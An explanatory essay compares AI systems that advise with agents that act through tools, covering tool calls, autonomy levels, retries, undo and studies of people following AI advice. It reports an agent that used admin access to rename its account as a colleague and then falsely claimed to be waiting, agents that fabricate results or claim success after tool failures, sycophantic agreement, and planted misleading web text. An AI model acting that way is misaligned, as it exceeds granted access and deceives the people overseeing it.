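# AI systems that act through tools compared with AI systems that only advise

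## What separates an AI system that advises from one that acts?

An advice-only AI system produces outputs that take effect only if a person carries them out. A chatbot that explains a tax rule or recommends a stock is advice-only, since nothing changes until somebody files the return or buys the shares. Other AI systems have tools, which are functions the system can call to read from, compute with or change something outside itself. With the right tools, a system can file the return or buy the shares directly. Both kinds usually run on the same language models, which developers train on large amounts of text and which produce text in reply to text. In *How are AI agents used?*, a survey of publicly available tools, Stein (2026) notes that a language model alone can draft correspondence, while a model with tools can send the email, often with relatively little human oversight.

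Whether an AI system advises or acts affects who can catch its mistakes and who is held responsible for them. This distinction is also the basis of a proposal in AI safety to limit the most capable systems to giving advice.

### One card dispute, four set-ups

Suppose a hardware shop charges a customer's bank card twice for one $84 purchase. She asks an AI system to help her get the second $84 back. Her bank's dispute form lists several reasons, including "duplicate charge" and "I did not make this purchase". If she picks the wrong one, the bank may treat it as fraud and cancel her card.

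In the simplest set-up, the system explains how to dispute the charge and the customer does it herself. She finds the charge in the bank's app, chooses a reason and attaches the receipt. If the system mistakenly recommends the fraud option, she has a fair chance of noticing, because the bank's form also shows her the other options. The dispute goes ahead only if she submits it.

When an AI system drafts a letter alleging fraud, the user can still read, change or discard the draft, and she is the one who sends it. But she no longer has to work out the claim herself, and signing such a letter takes less thought than writing one.

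Now give the system a web browser and her bank login. It finds the two charges, fills in the dispute form and stops, with a message asking her to approve. She presses a button and the software submits the form. She has authorised the last step without performing it. What she can see is whatever the message displays, which may be the whole form or may be just "Submit dispute for $84?", and in the latter case she can't catch a wrong reason there. She can stop the submission, though not the login or the reading of her statement, which have already happened. (Whether people read such messages with any care is a separate question, with its own evidence.)

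Alternatively, the system files the dispute itself after the customer types one sentence. She can interrupt it partway if she is watching. Otherwise she learns of the filing from a confirmation message, or when her card fails at a till. She can then withdraw the dispute, but the bank may already have cancelled the card and written to the shop.

A system that can submit the form, instead of only drafting the letter, can change something at the bank. It has this ability whether it waits for her approval or files at once, and the only difference is whether she has to agree first.

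### How text becomes an action

A language model outputs text, which does not by itself carry out an action such as submitting a form to a bank. The model takes text as input, computes which word fragment is likely to come next, adds a fragment, and repeats.

Ordinary software around the model does the rest. A developer writes a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it needs, and the application sends this list to the model with the user's request. For the card dispute, the list might include a tool named "file_dispute" that needs a transaction number, an amount and a reason. When a tool would help, the model can respond with a tool call instead of prose. A tool call is a short structured request that gives the tool's name and a value for each input. The surrounding software recognises the call, runs the matching code and adds the result to the text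 the model receives next. *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this arrangement as a contract in which the model "never runs anything on its own". The code may run in the developer's application or, as with Anthropic's web search tool, on the model company's servers, and whoever runs it can also refuse to do so.

An agent is an AI system that calls tools in a loop, using each result to choose its next step. In the card dispute, one call fetches the statement, which shows two charges of $84 on the same day. The model then makes a call that opens the dispute form and another that submits it. If the bank's site rejects the submission because the date is in the wrong format, the software passes the error message back as text, and the model repeats the call with the date rewritten. Nobody programmed a response to that particular error,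 unlike in older automation such as a standing order, which repeats a fixed instruction. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues from the period when GPT-4 was current, defines agentic systems partly by this ability to take actions that consistently contribute to a goal over time without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance.

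The common standard for connecting tools to models is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic announced in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). The Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation compares it to a USB-C port, which lets many devices use the same plug. For example, a bank could write a small program, called a "server", that lists the bank's tools. Any AI application that supports MCP, such as ChatGPT or Claude, could then call them.

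The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but the protocol "does not mandate any specific user interaction model". The same bank tool could therefore serve both the application that waits for the customer's approval and the one that files immediately.

### Tools that read, analyse and act

Tools differ in what they do to the world. Stein sorts them into perception tools, which access and read data; reasoning tools, which analyse data or concepts; and action tools, which directly modify something external, whether by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Stein also separates narrow tools, which work in one constrained setting, from general ones. Examples of each:

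| | Reads | Analyses | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Search Ticketmaster for tickets | Work through biomedical research questions | Send cryptocurrency through Coinbase |
| General | Search the internet | Check any website for accessibility | Operate a computer by mouse clicks |

A tool that moves a mouse and clicks can do much of what a person could do at the same screen, while a tool that submits dispute forms can do only that. A system with the mouse tool may therefore be able to file disputes even if its list of tools doesn't include one for filing them.

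An application that asks permission before acting, but not before reading, has to know which tools only read and which act. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a tool's author label whether the tool changes anything, whether the change is destructive or only adds something, whether repeating the call is safe, and whether the tool deals with outside parties. If the author supplies no labels, the application is supposed to assume the worst on every count. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, these labels are only hints. A server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files, so an application can't always tell from a label whether a tool only reads. For a guarantee, the blog recommends network controls and sandboxing (running the software in a sealed-off environment).

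### Action space and autonomy

An AI system's action space is the set of things it can do with its tools and credentials. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach the files in a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a dedicated Drive tool, supplies a browser tool along with the Google login, or supplies a code-execution tool along with access tokens.

Autonomy is how far a system proceeds without a person directing or approving its steps. It can vary independently of the action space, as Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, shows. Claude Code can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, so its action space is very large. But its default settings required users to approve each action by hand, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which kept its autonomy low. Switching on automatic approval greatly increases its autonomy without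 changing its action space.

The reverse combination also exists. For the same study, Anthropic had Claude score 998,481 tool calls sampled from its customers' systems from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, then averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Routine checks on whether a computer system was running properly averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Calls that retrieved patients' medical records for a user averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. These scores are a model's estimates, each based on a single call, and some of the activity may have been simulated. Risk here means how badly one action could turn out, which is not quite the same as action space, the number of actions available. Still, the scores fit the view that a system's independence and the stakes of what it does can vary separately.

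Stein attributes an AI system's autonomy to how people configure it rather than to which tools it has. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a paper on the site of the Centre for the Governance of AI, similarly proposes scoring an agent's autonomy by inspecting its orchestration code, the software that runs the agent, without having the agent perform any tasks. This should capture much of an agent's autonomy but probably not all of it, because models differ in how readily they stop. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. A model that stops to ask which of two $84 charges is the mistake has lowered its own autonomy, even if its settings allow it to continue.

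### Levels of automation

Engineers were grading the ground between advice and action long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles whose operators supervised a partly automatic machine, and their report is the origin of a ten-step scale of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave the scale the form in which most people now know it. Here it is in paraphrase, with the card dispute alongside:

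| Level | What the computer does | In the card dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The customer deals with the bank alone |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | Lists every way to contest the charge |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Picks out the two most promising |
| 4 | Suggests one | Explains how to file, or drafts the letter |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Fills in the form and waits |
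| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Files in an hour unless she objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Files and sends a confirmation |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Files, and reports it if she enquires |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Files, and may or may not mention it |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Files regardless of her instructions |

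At levels 2 to 4 the computer advises, and from level 5 up it carries out the action. From level 7 up, the levels differ mostly in what the person finds out afterwards, which the phrase "files the dispute itself" doesn't specify. The scale is coarser at the advice end, where explaining the procedure and drafting the letter share a level even though they leave the customer with quite different amounts of work.

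A single number also doesn't show which part of the job the computer has taken over. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided the work into four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. In the card dispute, these would be fetching the statement, spotting the duplicate, choosing to contest it, and submitting the form. Stein's three kinds of tool match acquiring, analysing and carrying out fairly well. None of them matches deciding, because in an agent the language model chooses the next step.

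Shavit and colleagues likewise reject a sharp boundary between agents and other AI systems. In their account, a system's "agenticness" increases with the complexity of the goals it can achieve, the complexity of the environments it can achieve them in, how well it adapts to the unexpected, and how far it can work without supervision.

Others want a threshold. *When the Machine Starts to Act*, a researcher's account of a paper in the journal *Minds and Machines*, gives four criteria for when an output stops being advice and becomes an act: the system can change something outside itself, it chooses the means, the consequences are hard to undo, and the action matters for people, rights, resources, institutions or trust. An agent that picks a reason from the bank's list and files the dispute plausibly meets all four. But a program that submits, word for word, the form the customer dictated has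 also acted, though it chose nothing. So has a program that adds an entry to her calendar, even though she can delete it in a second. Only the first criterion, the ability to change something outside the system, separates action from advice. The other three are better read as measures of how concerning an action is.

By that test, a system that only searches the web is still close to an adviser, even if it calls its search tool dozens of times in a loop. It gathers information, and perhaps analyzes it, but leaves the customer to deal with the bank. It does have some contact with the outside world, since each search sends a query to another computer and the pages that come back may contain text planted to mislead the model. But the bank receives nothing until the customer contacts it. If a browser that can click and type replaces the search tool, and the customer supplies her login, the same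 model can file the dispute.

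## Why do tools enlarge what a system can bring about?

Connecting a language model to a browser and a bank login allows more of what it decides to happen, but does not make it any better at deciding what to do. Several mechanisms produce this effect, and they are easier to assess separately because some depend on conditions that often don't hold.

### Nobody to persuade, nothing lost on the way

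A system that only advises depends on people to act on its recommendations. The share they act on, called uptake, varies by setting but is rarely 100%. The customer with the double charge might read a good explanation of how to dispute it and decide that $84 isn't worth an evening, or plan to do it on Saturday and forget. An agent with her login can file the dispute after her original request, without her doing anything more.

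People who do act on advice often change it. She might leave out the receipt, choose a different reason from the bank's list, or ring the shop instead. People filter a system's recommendations by changing them, refusing them or leaving parts out. When the agent submits the form, the bank receives exactly the reason the model chose. This helps only if the reason was right, because people can stop bad recommendations as well as good ones. If she had filled in the form herself, she might have noticed that the second $84 was for something her husband bought.

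### Many actions at once, at any hour

Software can run continuously, and an operator can run many copies of it. Programming agents, however, have usually stopped after a while to ask a question or wait for instructions. In an engineering post, Anthropic describes a short script that avoids this by starting the model on a new task as soon as it finishes the last one.

Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports a much larger case, in which Anthropic ran 1,000 agents in parallel for 28.7 hours, with no researcher steering them, to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check step by step. An earlier effort, with dozens of agents and a researcher directing the work, had taken 11 days. The comparison favours the larger team because it had a newer model and started with 47 intermediate results from the earlier proof. Still, few human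 organisations could have a thousand people work on one problem overnight.

A simple model puts these mechanisms together:

effects per day = outputs × uptake × share carried out as specified

These figures are invented to illustrate the model. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs a day. If people act on 30% of them and carry out 60% of those as specified, the advice has 180 effects. If the system acts unattended, it can have up to 1,000. If one reviewer takes two minutes to check each action before it runs, she can approve at most 240 in an eight-hour day.

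On these numbers, careful review removes most of the gain from letting the system act. Checking all 1,000 actions would take more than four full-time reviewers, or one who spends about 29 seconds on each. The programmer Simon Willison ran into the same limit with coding agents. He writes in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle* (2025) that AI-generated code needs review, so the natural bottleneck is how fast he can review the results.

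The model gives every effect equal weight, and it counts a recommendation that somebody improved as a loss. The figure of 1,000 is also an upper limit, since some of the agent's own attempts will fail. And a chatbot with millions of users can have a large total effect even if only a small share of them follow its advice.

### Actions that build on earlier actions

An AI system that only advises can plan a long sequence of steps, but a person has to carry out each one. If 20% of the people who reach each step of a five-step plan give up there, only about a third finish it.

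An agent keeps the results of its actions and can use them later. It can log in tomorrow to an account it opens today, and next week it can add a receipt it downloaded from the shop's website to the dispute form. In the Fermat run, the agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work, so each could build on the others' work.

### General tools and unlisted routes

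Nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do with a web browser or a tool that runs code, so Stein treats general-purpose action tools like these as enlarging an agent's action space the most.

The Fermat run shows how useful this can be. The earlier team used a platform built for dividing up proofs. The larger team had a command line, a file editor, software for checking proofs and an ordinary database. Its only guidance on how to organise itself was an instruction that one lead agent should hand out the work.

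General tools also let a system pursue a task in ways that nobody wants. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company whose task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. The agent had an administrator's login to the company chat. It opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner", which a tool that could only send messages would not have allowed. It then sent its question to a different colleague and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

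### Feedback and retries

A system that only advises usually doesn't learn how its advice turned out. If a bank rejects a form that a customer filled in on the system's advice, the system finds out only if she tells it. A system that submits the form itself sees the rejection within seconds and can try again.

Retrying failed steps can greatly improve an agent's chance of finishing a task. Suppose a task has twenty steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and a single failed step ruins the task. The chance that all twenty succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the agent can retry each failed step once, the chance that both attempts fail is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The chance of finishing the task rises to 0.9975²⁰, or about 95%.

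*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of formula to estimate the length of task a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of finishing drops below one half after about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. For the agent above, this is 14 steps without retries and 277 with one retry per step.

Richer feedback helps in practice. In *Fly-by-Code* (2026), agents wrote programs to make a simulated drone handle objects. They succeeded on 48.3% of attempts when they received a trace of how each program had run, and on 75% when they could also inspect the result from new angles and test their guesses about what had gone wrong.

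The twenty-step calculation, however, depends on two assumptions that may not hold: that the agent notices every failure, and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first.

Agents miss many tool failures that produce no error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports 1,920 trials in which researchers planted faults in the tools of six models. Agents recognised that something was wrong 91.3% of the time when the tool gave an error message, but only 58.8% of the time when it returned a wrong value in the right format. At those rates, the chance of finishing the twenty-step task falls from 95% to 88% if every failure produces an error message, and to 64% if every failure is a wrong value in the right format.

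Some agents invent a result when a tool fails. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs with a faulty tool, and in 6% to 26% they confidently reported results they had never obtained. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested six models on tasks where a tool had failed. The models falsely reported success in 22.8% of responses, but in only 0.8% when they had to use a structured format that required evidence.

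Feedback can also be wrong, and then it may be worse than none. In *ExecCritic* (2026), the same program-repair agent fixed 61.2% of the bugs with no tests, 65.3% with tests written by a strong model, and 57.3% with tests written by a weaker one. Accurate feedback doesn't guarantee a repair either. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) found that agents often failed to repair a program even after running it and reading the output.

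As for the second assumption, a retry often repeats the original mistake. Sinha and colleagues found that models make more errors when the record they are working from already contains their own errors. Larger models were no better, though models that reason at length before answering largely avoided the problem. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found none in which the response to a problem fully removed the original mistake. The agents' new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind the mistake. Since all 95 runs had failed, the study can't show how often retries work, and a language model did the classifying. If a retry is certain to repeat the mistake, the chance of finishing the twenty steps goes back to 36%.

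*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, calls the assumption that errors are independent "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". In one simulation it discusses, models ran a vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into loops from which it rarely recovered. An average success rate per step doesn't predict that pattern.

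The calculation also fails for irreversible steps, because a second attempt doesn't undo the first. Suppose one of the twenty steps is telling the bank why the customer disputes the charge. If the agent alleges fraud by mistake, it can send a correction, but the bank has already read the allegation. With one irreversible step, the chance of completing all twenty steps without a lasting mistake is about 91%, and with five it is about 75%.

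Retrying a request can add to the damage. Ordinary payment software avoids paying twice by marking each request so that the recipient can recognise a duplicate. Wang and colleagues point out that a language model writes its request from scratch each time, so the second version may not match the first.

### Undoing a wrong action

A user can ignore a wrong sentence from a chatbot, but if an agent takes a wrong action, somebody has to undo it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) write in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that "Tool use turns model mistakes into state changes". A small misreading of an instruction that would lead a chatbot to write an incorrect paragraph can lead an agent to delete data or change who has access to it.

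Restoring the agent to an earlier state does not undo what it did. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent knows from what it has changed in the world, because the two need different kinds of reversal. In the simulated company, wiping the agent's memory would have ended its wait for a reply, but Alex Turner's name would still have been on the account.

According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), an exact undo has three requirements. The previous state must be fully recorded. Whoever is responsible for the undo must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A mistaken fraud claim fails at least the last two, because only the bank can reinstate the customer's card and it may already have written to the shop. A backup doesn't help when the mistake was to disclose something.

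Undoing a change can do harm even when the undo succeeds. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a file, simulated later changes by somebody else, and then restored the saved copy. This brought back the original text but erased the later changes. A more careful procedure merged the two sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs, but had to leave overlapping changes unresolved.

They also rated 536 tools on a five-level scale. Most of the tools (62.1%) only read, so there is nothing to undo. Another 21.5% fell into the most serious class, which includes any tool that sends content to outsiders. That class makes up more than half of the 203 tools that do more than read. The ratings are drafts and may be too optimistic. When one author reviewed 148 of them, largely by approving an AI system's suggestions, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a more serious class.

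### Delay before discovery

The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more there is to undo. Suppose 2% of the invented system's 1,000 daily outputs are wrong. If the system only advises, and people follow bad recommendations as readily as good ones, about four of the 20 wrong outputs would take effect each day. If it acts unattended, all 20 would. If nobody notices for five days, there would be 100 wrong actions to undo, along with any later actions that depended on them.

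Mistakes can stay hidden for most of a task. In the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the typical mistake entered about 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible after about another two-thirds of the run. In 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Almost none of these runs touched a shared or outside system, so they show how long a mistake can survive but provide little evidence about how much damage it does in the meantime.

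Memory can extend the delay beyond a single task. Many agents store notes for later sessions, and Kasneci and Kasneci warn that an agent may retrieve a stored error as if it were established knowledge. An agent that wrongly notes "this customer's card was stolen" could act on the note months after the dispute is over.

### Correlated errors

Agents that run on the same model are likely to make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance per day of filing a false fraud claim with a bank. If their mistakes are independent, the bank receives about ten false claims every day and can hire staff to deal with them. If their mistakes are perfectly correlated, it receives none on most days and 1,000 about once every 100 days. The average is still ten a day, but the bank may be unable to handle 1,000 claims at once.

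Bad advice from a shared model would also reach all 1,000 customers. But they would act on it at different times, and many wouldn't act on it at all, so others could hear about the first complaints before acting.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising this problem in 2021 under the name algorithmic monoculture. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organisation and still leave society worse off, because its failures are correlated.

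Buying models from different companies may help less than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting, where the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82.

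Question difficulty may be a simpler explanation for some of this agreement. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two unrelated models will tend to fail together if some questions are harder than others. Difficulty explains why both models are wrong better than it explains why they choose the same wrong answer, although a question with one especially plausible wrong option could lead both models to choose it.

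All of these experiments measured answers, so it is less clear how correlated actions would be. Stein expects the actions of AI agents to be more correlated than those of the people they replace, but says the resulting risks to society are mostly theoretical so far.

### What tools do not add

A model that plans badly will act badly. If it misunderstands the bank's rules, it can use a browser to file the wrong dispute sooner. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including two of the strongest available, tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

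Models also still make mistakes on easy tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed on every try across a family of related questions. Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, a weakness that could matter for agents that work from screenshots.

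Running more agents doesn't necessarily make up for such weaknesses. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that parallel agents mostly add speed, and that their gains on harder problems shrink quickly. He notes that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. The Fermat proof is a partial counterexample, since 1,000 agents completed a very hard task in little over a day. But mathematicians had known the theorem was true since the 1990s, the agents had a list of milestones to prove, and a computer checked every step. Few tasks outside mathematics and programming offer such reliable feedback.

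Some outcomes also need a particular person to take part. An agent can book a blood test, but the patient has to show up for it. It can draft a will, which in most places has no force until the person signs it, and it can schedule an operation but can't consent for the patient. If a bank requires a customer's fingerprint before it reinstates her card, the agent has to ask her for it, and she can refuse.

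## How much can a system change by advice alone?

When a system can only advise, people can refuse its suggestions at every step. Researchers have measured how often people follow AI advice in medicine, finance, politics and everyday life, and how much of the advice they carry out when they do. The results vary widely. The systems in these trials could only advise, except in a few experiments that also gave the same model a way to act.

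### What people report and what they choose

One of the highest figures for how often people follow AI advice comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked for 20 minutes with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice.

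In the hobby group, 59.5% also said they followed the advice. That is a lot for people who hadn't brought the model a problem, and it suggests "followed the advice" can mean very little. Someone who already planned to go running on Sunday can truthfully say she followed a suggestion to run more. Self-reports don't show what people did, how closely it matched the recommendation, or whether they would have done it anyway. People may also misremember, or give the answer they think the researchers want.

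The gap of 16 percentage points between the groups is better evidence, because both groups answered the same question and probably exaggerated to a similar degree. It suggests that people act more on advice about personal problems than on tips about hobbies, though the hobby conversations also contained less advice. The trial can't show how people would have behaved without advice, since everyone in it talked to the chatbot.

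The advice did not leave people better off than a chat about hobbies. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who said they had followed the advice reported larger gains in well-being than those who hadn't, but the same was true in the hobby group, so those who followed the advice may have been more motivated to change something.

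People's choices are stronger evidence than their recollections. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw an AI recommendation and could revise their choice. A randomly selected half saw an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo, and the other half saw a cautious one from GPT-4o. Both were leading models when the experiment took place in spring 2024.

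About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over to the final portfolios. Most participants (81%) changed their portfolios, and nearly all of those moved towards the recommendation, but on average only about halfway. In the simple model of effects per day, uptake would be high, but much of the effect would be lost in execution. A short explanation of the recommended portfolio made no detectable difference.

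### Where good advice gets lost

Medical advice can lose much more. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a trial in which 1,298 people in the UK read descriptions of somebody falling ill. For each description, they had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all released in spring 2024. Others used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

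When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They were worse at naming conditions than people without an assigned model, and no better at choosing what to do.

In the transcripts, users often left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only partial information. Partly as a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Users then dropped roughly half of those correct suggestions. They had trouble telling which ones were correct, since the models suggested about two conditions per conversation and only a third of the suggestions were right. The models were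 also inconsistent. When two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

These models are now more than two years old. They already scored 94.9% at naming conditions when tested alone, so more medical knowledge could hardly have helped with that, but a newer model might ask better questions. Real patients might also do better than the participants, who worked from a description of someone else's illness.

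Some tasks need skills that text doesn't easily convey. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed 153 novices through eight weeks of hands-on laboratory work. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available partway through. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without them.

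Those percentages represent four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. When the researchers pooled results from all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. It is therefore fair to say that the trial found no significant benefit, but not that the models had no benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show people what to do with their hands.

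The result was different for tasks done on a computer, where a person can copy a model's written answer and doesn't need practised manual skill. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with models outperformed novices without them on seven of eight sets of digital biology tasks. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

### Doctors who rework the advice

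People can also improve on advice before they act on it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested this by asking 228 critical care physicians in the United States to choose treatments in difficult written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The advice came from a prediction model built for this purpose from hospital records, not from a chatbot, and much of it was poor in these cases.

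Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose one that a panel of experts considered optimal 56.3% of the time. If they had always followed the recommendation, their choice would have been optimal only 31.8% of the time. The recommendation still influenced them, since they picked the exact treatment recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for physicians who saw no advice. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a similar treatment, such as one with a different amount of fluid, and similar treatments were far more likely to be optimal than less similar ones. A few physicians said the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

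A count of accepted recommendations would miss this influence, because a physician who adjusts a bad plan into a good one would be counted as rejecting the advice. It is less clear from the study whether the advice helped. Physicians chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time with the advice and 47.1% of the time without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Advice can also reach an expert through somebody else. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. They offered randomly chosen patients a chatbot to consult before seeing the doctor. Neither the chatbot nor the patient could prescribe anything, but the share of visits that ended in a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and the share that included a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points,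 from 23%.

Only 17% of the patients who were offered the chatbot used it. If the offer had no effect on the others, dividing its average effect by 0.17 gives the effect among users, which was about 27 percentage points fewer prescriptions and 16 percentage points more testing. Both changes matched the chatbot's advice. It attached warnings to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. The changes were concentrated among doctors who had described themselves as open to patients' input.

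### Advice that agrees with the user

People may also trust an adviser, find the conversation convincing, and then do what they were going to do anyway. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 572 people, some of whom advised the others. The decision-makers entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of the prize to give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the choice with GPT-5.5, a much newer model than GPT-4o, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

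Participants rated the model as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of several pounds, and participants were deciding about money they would probably never win.

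One likely reason for the result is that GPT-5.5 mostly agreed with people. It affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47%. When asked to make the decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but in conversation it suggested donations averaging £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

Uptake can therefore overstate influence. If someone already plans to give £20, is told that £20 is a good choice and then gives it, they have followed the advice, but it hasn't changed what they did. Some of the 75.6% in the UK trial may likewise have already planned to do what they were advised. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to report following the advice when the model had flattered them or sought their approval, though a broader measure of sycophancy showed no such link.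 Flattery might make people more willing to act, or it might accompany advice they already wanted to hear.

### Trust, stakes and effort

People sometimes trust AI advice without good reason. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments that asked 3,132 participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The questions were chosen because the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment without money at stake, people with no AI advice declined 17% of the time and answered correctly 28% of the time. With AI advice available, people declined 1% of the time and answered correctly 10% of the time, and were much more confident.

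Money made participants somewhat more careful. When a correct answer earned ten cents and a wrong one cost ten cents, they asked for advice on 4.93 of the six questions, down from 5.44, and the share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17%. Yet in the UK trial more than 60% of people reported following even high-stakes advice, and the rate did not clearly depend on the stakes. Marcoccia and colleagues assigned the stakes at random, which makes their result better evidence of cause and effect, but the sums were tiny. The UK trial used real problems, but participants chose them and a language model rated the stakes. People with more at stake may also have been more determined to do something. Higher stakes can make people more cautious, but there is little evidence that they reliably do so in everyday life.

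The effect of advice also depends on how confident people are in their own judgement. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people financial questions with sound advice written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the system advised on every question, people who rated their own financial skill highly switched to its recommendation 38.2% of the time, compared with 73.4% for everyone else. Many of these refusals did no harm, because each question had two good answers.

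Acceptance among the self-rated experts rose to 53.3% when the system had stayed silent on some earlier questions. Wolczynski and colleagues think this is because weighing advice takes mental effort, especially for people who already have a view. An adviser that comments on everything may therefore have less influence on some users.

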